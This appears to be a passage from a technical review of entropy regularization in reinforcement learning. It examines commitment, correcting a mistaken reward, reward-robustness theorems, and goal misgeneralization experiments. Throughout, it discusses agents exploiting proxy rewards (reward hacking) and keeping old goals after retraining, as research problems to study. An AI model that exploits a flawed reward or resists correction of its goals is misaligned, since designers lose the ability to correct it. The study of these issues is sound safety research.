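Ahmed and colleagues tested whether entropy helps even without sampling noise, so they computed the gradient exactly. Their agent started in the top-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They trained it from many random initial policies, and about 25% of the runs ended with a suboptimal policy. When they added entropy to the reward and reduced its weight during training, no runs did.

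This is consistent with the proof that policies eventually converge without entropy, because the agent always started in the same corner, which broke the proof's condition about starting states, and the runs were finite. To see why the runs failed, Ahmed and colleagues moved a suboptimal policy's parameters in random directions and measured how the return changed. Without entropy, the policy sat in a very flat region where no direction they sampled improved it, but with entropy, many did. They also followed a straight line through parameter space from a suboptimal policy to an optimal one. On the original objective, the line passed through policies worse than those at either end. When they added entropy and made the policies along the line more random, the objective changed smoothly and in some cases rose steadily.

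In a second set of experiments, on simulated robots, the researchers set the spread of a Gaussian policy directly instead of adding an entropy term, and they evaluated the resulting policies without randomness. On the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker, policies trained with more randomness earned 2 to 8 times the final reward of those trained with the smallest spread. The best learning rate was ten times larger at a spread of 1 than at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, every level of randomness gave a similar final reward, and the researchers found no paths connecting poor and good policies.

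The grid experiment used only five random seeds per setting, and training might not find a straight path between two policies even if one exists. Still, the experiment is good evidence that entropy can help a policy leave a poor solution. Entropy could help because the training reward was larger in the other corner. If a proxy puts the larger reward in the wrong corner, the smoother objective will probably lead the agent there more reliably.

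### When the agent learns from samples

Sampling makes it harder for entropy to correct a policy that is already nearly deterministic. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (Ding, Zhang and Lavaei, 2021) plots the regularized objective for two actions worth 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1. The optimum is a 73/27 split, but the objective becomes almost flat when the difference between the two scores, g, is large. The two-action equation also shows this. Entropy and reward together move g back towards the optimum at about 0.0008 per unit of time when g = 10, and at about 0.00000008 when g = 20. Sampling noise can easily exceed updates that small.

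Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, no action's probability falls below some positive floor during regularized training. Ding and colleagues point out that this can fail with sampled gradients, because a run of unlucky samples can carry the policy into the flat region. They average each update over a large batch of samples early in training, then use small batches once the policy is near the optimum. This method reaches the regularized optimum with high probability, but the amount of data it requires depends exponentially on some features of the problem, so the proof does not give a practical batch size.

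Lu and colleagues ran a more direct test on bandits with ten actions. In their hard condition, the policy started with a probability of about 99.9% on the worst action and learned from sampled rewards for a million updates. Ordinary training without entropy struggled to leave this starting policy. A version that began with a high temperature and halved it in stages did better than every other method they tried. A version with a fixed temperature of 0.1 could not reach the best policy, because the entropy term kept it partly random. The staged method's advantage was specific to bad starting policies, since it did only about as well as comparable methods without entropy when training started from a uniform policy. Lu and colleagues did not prove that entropy gives a theoretical advantage, and their convergence guarantee for the staged method depends on an assumption about how quickly learning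 slows as the temperature τ falls.

In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), Garg, Tosatto and colleagues tested a case closer to that of a designer who discovers a mistake late. They trained agents on two standard control tasks, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm), and swapped the left and right actions halfway through. The swap changes what the actions do and leaves the reward function alone, but the agent has to unlearn a settled policy in either case. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the ordinary policy gradient did not recover on MountainCar. Adding entropy to the reward did not seem to improve its performance on either task.

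Garg and colleagues' own method did recover. The ordinary sampled update changes the score of the chosen action by an amount proportional to (R − b)(1 − π(a)), where R is the return and b is the critic's estimate. When the policy almost always picks the same action, 1 − π(a) is close to zero, so even a sharp fall in return barely changes that action's score. Their method drops that factor and changes only the chosen action's score. After the swap, returns fell well below the critic's old estimates, so the update lowered the score of each action the agent took, and the policy spread out again. On MountainCar, the policy's entropy jumped at about the time of the swap.

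An agent trained this way becomes more random when its expectations fail, whereas a fixed entropy term keeps it random all the time. This makes the method more attractive for late correction, but it can commit prematurely to a bad action if the critic's estimate is too low. The failure of the entropy term in this experiment is also a reason not to apply the two-action correction times to a full agent, whose critic must relearn too and whose network may have lost some of its ability to learn.

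### Delaying commitment and preventing it

A temporary entropy term delays commitment, while a permanent one can limit how far it goes. In the two-action case, keeping the intended action's probability above p indefinitely requires

τ > Δ / log((1 − p)/p).

A floor of 1% requires τ above 0.22Δ, and a floor of 10% requires τ above 0.46Δ. Any lower temperature only delays the policy's drop below the floor. The designer therefore also has to know roughly how strongly the proxy favours the wrong action.

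Most methods that aim for the best final return reduce τ over time. The staged method of Lu and colleagues does this, and Mei and colleagues suggest either switching entropy off after a first phase or lowering τ in proportion to 1/log t. Reducing τ makes sense if the reward is right and the danger is that the agent settles on a poor action before finding a better one, as in the grid experiment, because the agent then only needs entropy to delay its commitment.

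Lowering τ during training gives up much of entropy's protection against a mistaken reward. Suppose the two-action policy settles at τ = 0.5, where a correction would take 3.7 units. If the designer then switches entropy off and trains for another 1,000 units on the same mistaken reward, the correction takes about 1,006 units with entropy still off, almost as long as if entropy had never been used.

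Raising the temperature after the mistake is discovered helps less than keeping it high from the start. A policy that has settled at τ = 0.1 takes about 5,800 units to return to even odds, or about 2,000 if τ is raised to 0.5 at the moment of correction. If τ had been 0.5 throughout, the return would have taken 3.7 units. A designer who wants entropy to make late corrections easier therefore has to keep it high for as long as a correction might be needed.

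## Does the reward error fall inside the guarantee?

Easier correction only helps if somebody notices that the reward is wrong. Several theorems offer some protection even if nobody does. They show that a policy trained with an entropy term earns at least a certain return on a range of altered reward functions, called the policy's *robust set*, without further training. If the robust set includes the reward function the designer intended, the policy earns at least the guaranteed return on that function. But the set mostly covers errors that roughly cancel out across actions, whereas reward hacking usually exploits large errors in one direction.

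### A game against an adversary

The theorems treat training as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then alters the reward function to make that policy's return as low as possible. An adversary without limits could set every reward to minus a million, so a rule must limit the alterations. Adding an entropy term is equivalent to playing against an adversary bound by one particular rule.

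Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved a simple version. It rests on an older identity:

τ H(π) = min over q of E[ −τ log q(a) ]

Here the agent draws a from its policy π, and q can be any probability distribution over the actions. The minimum is at q = π. Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

E[r(a)] + τ H(π) = min over q of E[ r(a) − τ log q(a) ].

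The left side is the maximum-entropy objective. The right side is the policy's return after the adversary has replaced r with r − τ log q, using the most damaging q. A policy that maximizes the left side therefore also has the best possible worst case on the right. (The paper sets τ to 1.)

The probabilities in q must sum to 1, which limits the adversary. If the agent always picks action 1, the adversary can set q(1) = 1 and add nothing to that action's reward, but if the agent spreads its choices over several actions, the adversary has to add something to most of them.

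Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to a much wider class of objectives, including imitation of an expert. Their adversary can choose any reward function r′ but pays a price for moving away from r. For Soft Actor-Critic, the price is

τ · max over states of ( average over actions of exp((r − r′)/τ) − 1 ),

which grows exponentially with the size of a cut.

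They also proved that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, but so is every other policy. Husain and colleagues show that this reward has the form r′(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which gives every action in a state the same value, V(s). The regularized policy is special because no other policy has a better worst case.

### What the robust set contains

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the robust set for a KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀. With a uniform reference, this penalty is an entropy term minus a constant. Let Δr = r − r′, so that a positive Δr means a cut. An altered reward belongs to the robust set if, in every state,

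Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Δr(s,a)/τ) ≤ 1.

(The paper writes β for 1/τ, so the exponential becomes exp(βΔr).) For every reward function in this set, the policy's return is at least its original return minus its KL penalty. Training with a KL penalty maximizes this difference, and therefore the guarantee.

The paper proves this with convex duality, but for a single decision there is a shorter route. Because the logarithm is concave,

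log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≥ E[Δr(a)]/τ − KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation is over the policy's own actions. If the altered reward is in the robust set, the left side is at most zero. The policy's expected loss, E[Δr(a)], is then at most τ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The most damaging alteration is

Δr(a) = τ log( π(a)/π₀(a) ), or (1/β) log(π/π₀) in the paper's notation.

It cuts the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does and raises the reward of the others.

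Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the set with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the regularized policy picks them with probabilities of 0.574 and 0.426. The adversary cuts the first reward by log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139 and raises the second by 0.161, which brings both to 0.961. The policy is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.961 on any reward function in the set, compared with 0.972 on the original.

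The same formula gives the worst case for other policies:

| Policy | Return on the original reward | Worst case in the robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Regularized, τ = 1 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Uniformly random | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Always taking action 1 does badly because the adversary can cut its reward by almost log 2, or 0.69. To do this, the adversary must also raise the reward of action 2 enormously, but that doesn't help a policy that never takes action 2. The regularized policy avoids this problem, though its original return is 0.128 lower. A uniformly random policy, which ignores the reward, has nearly the same worst case as the regularized policy, so almost all of the robustness in this example comes from being random.

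The bound holds for any policy, whether or not training has converged, so a designer can calculate it from a policy's average reward and KL divergence. It applies only if the agent keeps sampling from that policy. If a designer trains with entropy regularization but the deployed agent always takes the most probable action, the first row of the table applies instead.

In a task with many steps, the adversary makes similar trades in each state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with a reward of 5 for collecting a pill and −1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the pill, the worst-case alteration cut the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. Stronger regularization protected against larger cuts but lowered the guaranteed return. These alterations don't much resemble typical specification errors, since a designer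 who overvalues the pill has no particular reason to undervalue the water at the same time.

### Entropy form and KL form

Eysenbach and Levine returned to the question in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), where they wrote that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". They added in an appendix that raising the temperature shrinks the robust set. Brekelmans and colleagues concluded the opposite on both points, finding that the robust set includes the original reward and grows with the temperature.

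Both papers are right about the sets they define. The difference comes from the constant τ log N, where N is the number of actions. Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy itself, and their condition for a single state has no reference policy in it:

Σ exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

If the reward does not change, every Δr is zero and the sum is N, so the original reward fails the test. Passing requires every action's reward to rise, by at least τ log N if they all rise equally.

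In exchange, the entropy form gives a larger guarantee. In the example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, it guarantees a return of 0.961 + log 2 = 1.654. No policy can earn more than 1.1 on the original reward, so a set of rewards with a guarantee of 1.654 cannot contain the original reward. The same is true of the example in the 2019 paper, where the rewards are 2 and 1 and the formula guarantees a return of 2.31.

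The next table gives both guarantees for rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 at three temperatures. The fourth column gives the limit on how much the adversary can cut either reward in the KL form.

| τ | Policy | Guaranteed return, KL form | Limit on a cut, KL form | Guaranteed return, entropy form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 / 0.047 | 1.036 | 0.069 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 0.574 / 0.426 | 0.961 | 0.69 | 1.654 |
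| 10 | 0.507 / 0.493 | 0.951 | 6.9 | 7.88 |

In the entropy form, raising the temperature increases the guaranteed value but reduces the set of reward functions the guarantee covers. At τ = 10, the guaranteed value is about seven times the largest original reward, so the guarantee holds only for reward functions with rewards high enough to reach it. The KL form describes how much worse the true reward can be before the policy fails, which a designer is more likely to want to know. It allows no cuts to the reward as τ approaches zero, and as τ becomes very large it requires only that the changes average out to no net cut under the reference policy.

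The choice between the two forms changes the interpretation, but it changes the policy only in tasks that the agent can end early, such as the five-position chain.

*Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the other direction, deriving the regularizer from the errors a designer wants to cover. Brekelmans and colleagues compared the set of altered rewards this gives for a KL penalty with their own. The 2021 paper limits each action's reward separately, which gives a smaller set with the same worst case. In the two-action example, both altered rewards would have to be at least 0.961, whereas the larger set lets one fall below that if the other rises enough.

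### Testing a real proxy

To apply the KL test, the designer sets Δr to the proxy reward minus the intended reward, so a positive Δr means the proxy overvalues an action. The designer usually doesn't know the intended reward, but a rough idea of the proxy's likely errors is often enough to tell whether they could pass the test.

A proxy that only overvalues actions always fails. Each overvalued action contributes more than its reference probability to the sum, so some other action has to contribute less, which means that the proxy has to undervalue it. When errors are small compared with τ, the test is approximately

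average undervaluation ≥ (variance of the error) / 2τ,

with both figures calculated under the reference policy. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore pass at τ = 0.1 only if the proxy undervalues actions by about 0.05 on average.

There is also a limit on any single overvaluation. No term in the sum can exceed 1 by itself, so

Δr(a) ≤ τ log( 1/π₀(a) ).

With ten actions, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23. If the proxy overvalues an exploit by more than that, the intended reward is outside the robust set, no matter how much the proxy undervalues the other actions.

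A trained reference policy changes these limits a lot. The limit is 4.6τ for an action the reference takes 1% of the time, but only 0.02τ for one it takes 98% of the time. A KL penalty towards a policy that rarely uses the exploit can therefore cover a larger error than an entropy term can. If the reference already uses the exploit most of the time, the penalty covers almost no error.

Failing the test does not make the policy's return zero. The inequality in the derivation also gives a weaker bound for rewards outside the set:

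intended return ≥ guaranteed return − τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ)

To see what this is worth, suppose there are ten actions. The proxy gives one of them, the exploit, a reward of 1, although its intended reward is 0. The other nine are worth 0.5 by either standard. The intended reward fails the test at every temperature, because the proxy undervalues nothing. The formulas give these results:

| Policy | Probability of the exploit | Lower bound on intended return | Actual intended return |
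|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized, τ = 0.1 | 94% | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Regularized, τ = 1 | 15% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Uniformly random | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At the lower temperature, both the bound and the policy are almost worthless. The higher temperature helps a great deal, but only by making the policy nearly random. Choosing at random does better still because the proxy contains no useful information here. If the proxy also separated good honest actions from bad ones, an intermediate temperature could be best.

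The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge is an example. The intended reward would be in the robust set only if the learned reward function had undervalued the other actions at the top of the ladder by enough to offset overvaluing staying there.

Passing the test is not enough either, because the guarantee is only a lower bound on return. Suppose the proxy rewards are again 1.1 and 0.8, but the intended rewards are 1.0 and 2.0. With τ = 1, the sum is 0.70, so the intended reward is well inside the set. The policy earns 1.43, comfortably above the guaranteed 0.961. But a random policy would earn 1.5 and the best policy 2.0. The guarantee holds even though the proxy has ranked the two actions in the wrong order and training has made the policy worse than chance. (Without regularization the policy would have earned 1.0, so the penalty did help.)

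The KL penalty adds up in longer tasks. For a nearly deterministic policy with four actions and a uniform reference, the penalty is almost τ log 4 per step, or about 139 over 1,000 steps at τ = 0.1. If the task has a single reward of 10 at the end, the guaranteed return is far below zero. Such guarantees are more informative when rewards are frequent or the policy stays close to its reference.

The robust set can also depend on the policy. The condition above applies to each state separately, and for a given reference and temperature it is the same for every policy. Eysenbach and Levine instead average a similar condition over the states that the policy visits. This allows a large error in one state if there is enough slack in others, and it ignores errors in states that the agent never reaches. But the average changes with the policy, so a designer who checks a policy and then trains it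 further has to check it again. The policy may have started visiting states where the proxy is badly wrong.

The experiments on reward robustness provide little evidence about which real reward errors fall inside the guarantee. In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine found that maximum-entropy training on five-action bandits converged to the policy with the best worst-case reward. Fictitious play, an older method for solving two-player games, failed unless it could also see the rewards of actions it had not taken. In 2021, they compared Soft Actor-Critic with a method without an entropy term on four simulated control tasks. Both did well on the original reward, but only Soft Actor-Critic did well on the worst-case reward, r − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, this is reward plus entropy, which is what Soft Actor-Critic optimizes (up to the temperature). The result therefore confirms that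 the algorithm optimizes its objective, but not that it helps against the mistakes designers make. Experiments with learned reward models are better evidence on that.

### When the agent does not know the goal

The adversary in these theorems is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Another result in the 2019 paper better matches a designer's ordinary uncertainty about which goal is right. In that setting, an agent tries to achieve an unknown goal, using the same policy on every attempt until it succeeds. Eysenbach and Levine asked which policy needs the fewest attempts on average.

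Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, with a 90% chance that it is in the left one. A policy that always looks left has a 10% chance of never finding the cookie. A policy that looks left 90% of the time needs two attempts on average. The best policy chooses each jar with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it holds the cookie, which gives a 75/25 split and an average of 1.6 attempts.

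Maximum-entropy training with τ = 1 produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The designer therefore has to put the uncertainty into the reward function beforehand. The entropy term then converts it into a suitable amount of randomness, but it can't add uncertainty that the designer didn't have. An agent with a memory does better than this policy because it can look left and then, if necessary, right, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

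The result can also be used to check a choice of temperature. Any policy from maximum-entropy training is optimal for some set of beliefs about the goal. For a single decision, those beliefs give each action a a probability of being the right one that is proportional to π(a)². In the earlier example with actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy at τ = 0.1 is optimal for a designer who thinks the third action has about a 1 in 75 million chance of being right, and few designers are that sure of a reward function.

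### Changes in the environment

The second paper by Eysenbach and Levine also covers changes in the *dynamics*, the rules that determine the next state after an action. The proof treats a change in the dynamics as if it were a change in the reward and then reuses the earlier argument. It applies when the original reward r is always positive and the agent trains on a different, *pessimistic* reward:

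(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(next state | s, a)

Here T is the number of steps in an episode. The logarithm compresses large rewards. The second term rewards the agent for going where the next state is hard to predict, since an adversary has more trouble exploiting such states. The designer has to know the dynamics to calculate this term, unless the noise is the same everywhere, which makes the term constant.

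The dynamics guarantee for ordinary maximum-entropy training on r therefore applies to the reward whose pessimistic version is r, not to r itself. If the noise is constant, that reward is proportional to exp(T·r). In a 100-step episode (T = 100), a difference of 0.1 in r changes it by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee can cover a reward very different from the one the designer wrote.

The size of the allowed change grows with the policy's entropy, which fits the intuition that a more random policy is harder to disrupt. But the paper uses an unusual measure of change, which becomes infinite if the new dynamics rule out something that was possible in training. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can shift where the agent ends up only by also making the movement noisier. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum-entropy training may not be robust to the sets of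 changes used in other work on robust control.

Their best-known experiment used a simulated arm that pushes a puck to a target. They trained one policy with an entropy weight of 0.01 and another with a weight of 0.00001, both without obstacles. They then placed three small blocks between the puck's starting point and the target. The policy with almost no entropy always used the same route and nearly always hit the blocks. The more random policy had learned many routes and often got past them. An impassable block rules out movements that were possible in training, so this change falls outside the theorem's set, and the experiment supports the intuition behind the theorem more than the theorem itself.

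In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In another test, they knocked a puck sideways 20 steps into an episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood the bigger knocks. On benchmark tasks that changed the masses of a robot's parts, maximum-entropy training with a large weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

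The maximum-entropy policy worked better than a deterministic policy with added noise. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the maximum-entropy policy acted precisely until it had passed them and more randomly afterwards, which often took it around a new obstacle. The noisy deterministic policy could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly regions on the way.

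These experiments are fairly convincing evidence that entropy can preserve several ways of reaching the same goal. They changed the environment but kept the reward and the intended goal fixed. An agent that knows many routes to the wrong goal would be robust in the same way, so the experiments don't show whether entropy affects which goal an agent learns when the reward is correct.

### Noisy observations

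A policy can also face errors in what it observes. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used PPO to train policies to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five entropy weights, including zero. They trained the policies without observation noise, then added noise and measured how much each policy's performance fell.

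On the Lorenz system, policies trained with higher entropy weights generally lost less performance. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, raising the weight reduced the loss up to a point and then increased it, most clearly at the highest weight. More entropy therefore does not always make a policy more robust.

The entropy weight in these runs fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, and every policy then trained on the same objective without entropy. The reward-robustness theorems therefore do not explain the difference, because they concern policies that optimize an objective with an entropy term. Early entropy seems to have led training to different networks. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust policies tended to have smaller weights, which limits how sharply a network's output can change in response to a small change in input. Such a policy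 should cope better with a noisy sensor, but its smoothness would not correct for a mistaken reward.

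## Does entropy change which goal is learned?

The robustness theorems deal with wrong reward functions. In goal misgeneralization, where the reward function is right, a more basic objection to an entropy term is that making actions more random cannot favour either the intended goal or the proxy if both require the same actions throughout training.

Two networks can give each action the same probability in every state that occurs in training, even if one responds to the coin and the other to the wall behind it. They earn the same reward and have the same entropy, so the training objective has the same value for both at any temperature τ. Raising τ makes both act more randomly, by the same amount. Which network training produces depends on which is easier to learn, and an entropy term could affect that only indirectly, by changing the course of learning.

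The objection has a gap, though, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues defined non-distinguishing levels by comparing only optimal policies, and an agent with an entropy term is not quite optimal. Suppose the coin lies on the shortest route to the wall, and a longer upper route misses it. An agent that always takes the shortest route gets the coin, so the level is non-distinguishing. But an agent that sometimes wanders onto the upper route reaches the wall without the coin and receives no reward. Its random actions have led it to a situation where the two goals diverge and only getting the coin is rewarded.

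### When random actions separate the goals

This reply works only if the agent can reach a state that separates the intended goal from the proxy. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as *reachable* if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it during training. In the original CoinRun training levels, no reachable state separated the coin from the wall.

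When separating states are reachable, visiting them can make a large difference. Weltevrede and colleagues built a small cross-shaped grid with four training levels. In each level, the agent starts on a different arm, against a different background colour, and has to move to the centre. Along the best paths, the colour perfectly predicts the correct action. An agent trained with PPO solved all four levels but failed when the background was white, a colour it had not seen in training. An agent that also trained from the other arms of each level saw every colour paired with every action, and it succeeded on the white background.

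The clearest evidence that commitment itself does damage comes from *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023). In its Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. At first it has to remember the signal. But once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, its position reveals which goal is correct, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. *Bad Habits* tests this by adding ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. Early in training, PPO agents got better at both the normal and the icy maze. Then, as they committed to particular paths, they lost the more general behaviour they had learned, and their performance on the icy maze fell.

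The later fall disappeared when Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. They added the noise to the environment because an entropy bonus makes it hard to guarantee a fixed rate of exploration, so the experiment did not vary the bonus.

The same remedy was not enough in their second environment, Key2Door, where the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. An agent that always fetches the key first can stop checking whether it has the key. If it then starts an episode beside the door, it tries to open the door without the key. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how often an agent would find itself beside the door without the key during normal training. The table adds the entropy of each two-way choice:

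| Probability of the best action | Entropy per choice (nats) | Share of visits beside the door without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | below 0.1% |

Between the first row and the last, entropy falls by about half, while the share of informative visits falls by a factor of more than 150. An informative visit, one made without the key, takes a whole run of wrong moves, and the probabilities of those moves multiply. For example, if a detour takes three moves that each have a 10% chance, the agent makes it once in a thousand attempts. When there are two actions, replacing 20% of the agent's choices with random ones produces the wrong move 10% of the time, as in the last row. The rarity of these runs probably explains why the noise failed in Key2Door, but in the Frozen T-Maze, a few stray moves can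 put the agent on the other path.

The learning rule also affects what the agent learns from these rare visits. Suau compared PPO agents that learned from advantages with agents that learned from raw action values, and only those that learned from advantages generalized in all three test environments. When the policy is fully random, moving towards the door has an advantage of −0.695 without the key and 0.305 with it, so each rare failure counts for more than each common success. Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in every batch, which removes this effect, and agents trained with the rescaling failed the Key2Door test. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in two of the three environments. Suau designed these environments to bring out the problem and draws no conclusions about more complex ones. Still, the result means two agents with the same entropy can learn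 different things.

More exploration is not always better either. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents, which learn action values from stored experience, on 200 levels of a four-room maze and tested them on 200 others. Agents that explored more throughout training covered more of the maze but generalized worse than agents trained with Explore-Go, the researchers' own method. Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps, discards them, and lets the agent solve the level from wherever it ends up. The agents that explored throughout had less accurate value estimates because they often saw the consequences of actions their policies would not have chosen. An entropy term resembles constant exploration more than Explore-Go, so a designer who mainly wants the agent to see unusual situations may do better to start episodes in them.

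The reply to the objection therefore holds when separating states are reachable, when the agent reaches them regularly, and when the learning rule doesn't let other states outweigh them. But most of this evidence concerns shortcuts in what the agent pays attention to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish these from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent behaves as if it had a different reward function. An agent that has taken the upper route and earned nothing could also learn just to avoid that route, without learning anything about coins.

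### Goals that persist through later training

Brown and Young measured agents' goals more directly. They trained PPO agents to find an object in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, given only an image of the maze. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. They trained 12 agents on a single object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of these agents on a second object for another 3 million. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents.

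Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that never appeared in training. They ran 100 episodes in each environment and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Training did not require consistent choices between objects the agent had never seen together, but the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Scores for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the preferred object in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. It does not measure how well training history predicts the agents' preferences.

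The agents' preferences reflected both training stages. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much the agent came to value the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could find the red cross by continuing to look for red.

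This apparent early commitment comes mainly from training on the early goal at all, and only slightly from training on it first. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and measured its error by the average KL divergence from the agent's actual choices. The full model's error was 0.1513. Treating both stages as simultaneous raised it by about 1%, to 0.1534, while ignoring the first stage raised it to 0.2041. When they fitted the model only to one-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage agents, ignoring order increased the error by 9%. The order effects appeared when the two goals shared a feature, and Brown and Young saw no strong ones otherwise.

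Every agent in the study had an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and each training sequence used only one random seed. The results show that goals can persist under a standard entropy bonus, but the study did not test whether a larger bonus would weaken them.

### What their model implies about temperature

The model offers an indirect answer. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' values, adjusted for how readily the network learns each one (its *salience*). When the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training adjusts the features to increase

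σ(v) + τ h(σ(v)),

where h is the entropy of the choice between reaching the goal and not reaching it. The gradient is proportional to

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)).

Training therefore raises the goal's value to 1/τ and no further. If all features are equally salient, this is the same equation as in the earlier two-action example, with Δ = 1.

Suppose a designer trains an agent on a red cross, then decides the goal should have been a red ring. Let τ = 0.2, so each stage raises its goal's value to 5, and let all feature values start at zero. After the first stage, red and cross are each worth 2.5. The red ring starts the second stage at 2.5 because it is red, and training splits the remaining 2.5 equally between red and ring. Red ends at 3.75 and ring at 1.25, while cross stays at 2.5 because no crosses appeared in the second stage.

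| | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| Value of cross | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Value of ring | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Red cross (old goal) | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Red ring (new goal) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of choosing the old goal over the new one | 78% | 65% |

The agent still prefers the old goal after it has finished training on the new one. Doubling the temperature τ halves every value, which brings the choice closer to 50/50 but leaves the order unchanged. In general, the old goal's value is higher by 1/(4τ), which is positive at any temperature, so raising the temperature never makes this agent prefer the ring.

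In the same model, the learned goal does change if the second-stage mazes contain both objects and only the red ring earns the reward. Training then stops when the agent reaches the ring with probability σ(1/τ), which is 99.3% at τ = 0.2. The old goal's share is at most 0.7%, compared with 78% when the cross was absent. When training separates the goals in this way, extra entropy weakens learning of the rewarded goal. Doubling τ to 0.4 lowers the ring's share to 92.4% and lets the old goal take up to 7.6%.

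Both calculations are inferences from the model, not experimental results. They assume that training converges, whereas Brown and Young simulate 100 updates per stage. Stopping there would reduce the 78% to about 73% and leave the 65% almost unchanged. More importantly, they fitted τ to the agents' behaviour and did not vary it in training. τ describes how reliably the agents pursue their goals, and its fitted value is 0.698, while the actual entropy coefficient is 0.01. Doubling that coefficient in PPO need not double τ. The model also has only ten adjustable values per agent, so it can't represent an entropy term that changes which features the network learns to detect.

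Given only the training history, it correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. This falls to 79.0% when Brown and Young remove the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest.

### Changing the levels instead

If the agent learns the wrong goal because the wrong and right goals rarely require different behavior in training, the direct remedy is to train more often on levels where they do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this without knowing the proxy in advance. They use *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. A policy that runs to the wall has no regret when the coin is at the wall and high regret when the coin is elsewhere. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find the ones where the proxy fails.

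The ideal version of this training is *minimax expected regret*. The adversary chooses the distribution of levels on which the policy has the highest expected regret, and the policy is trained to minimize that regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on any distribution of levels the adversary could have chosen.

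The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The best achievable worst case is therefore zero. A policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution, including whatever the agent meets after training. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when separating levels are rare. (If the policy cannot see the whole level, the theorem needs an extra allowance for the regret that no policy can avoid.)

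The theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the separating levels and that the designer can train in them. It does not protect against a faulty reward function, because the adversary would then look for levels where the agent falls short as measured by that reward.

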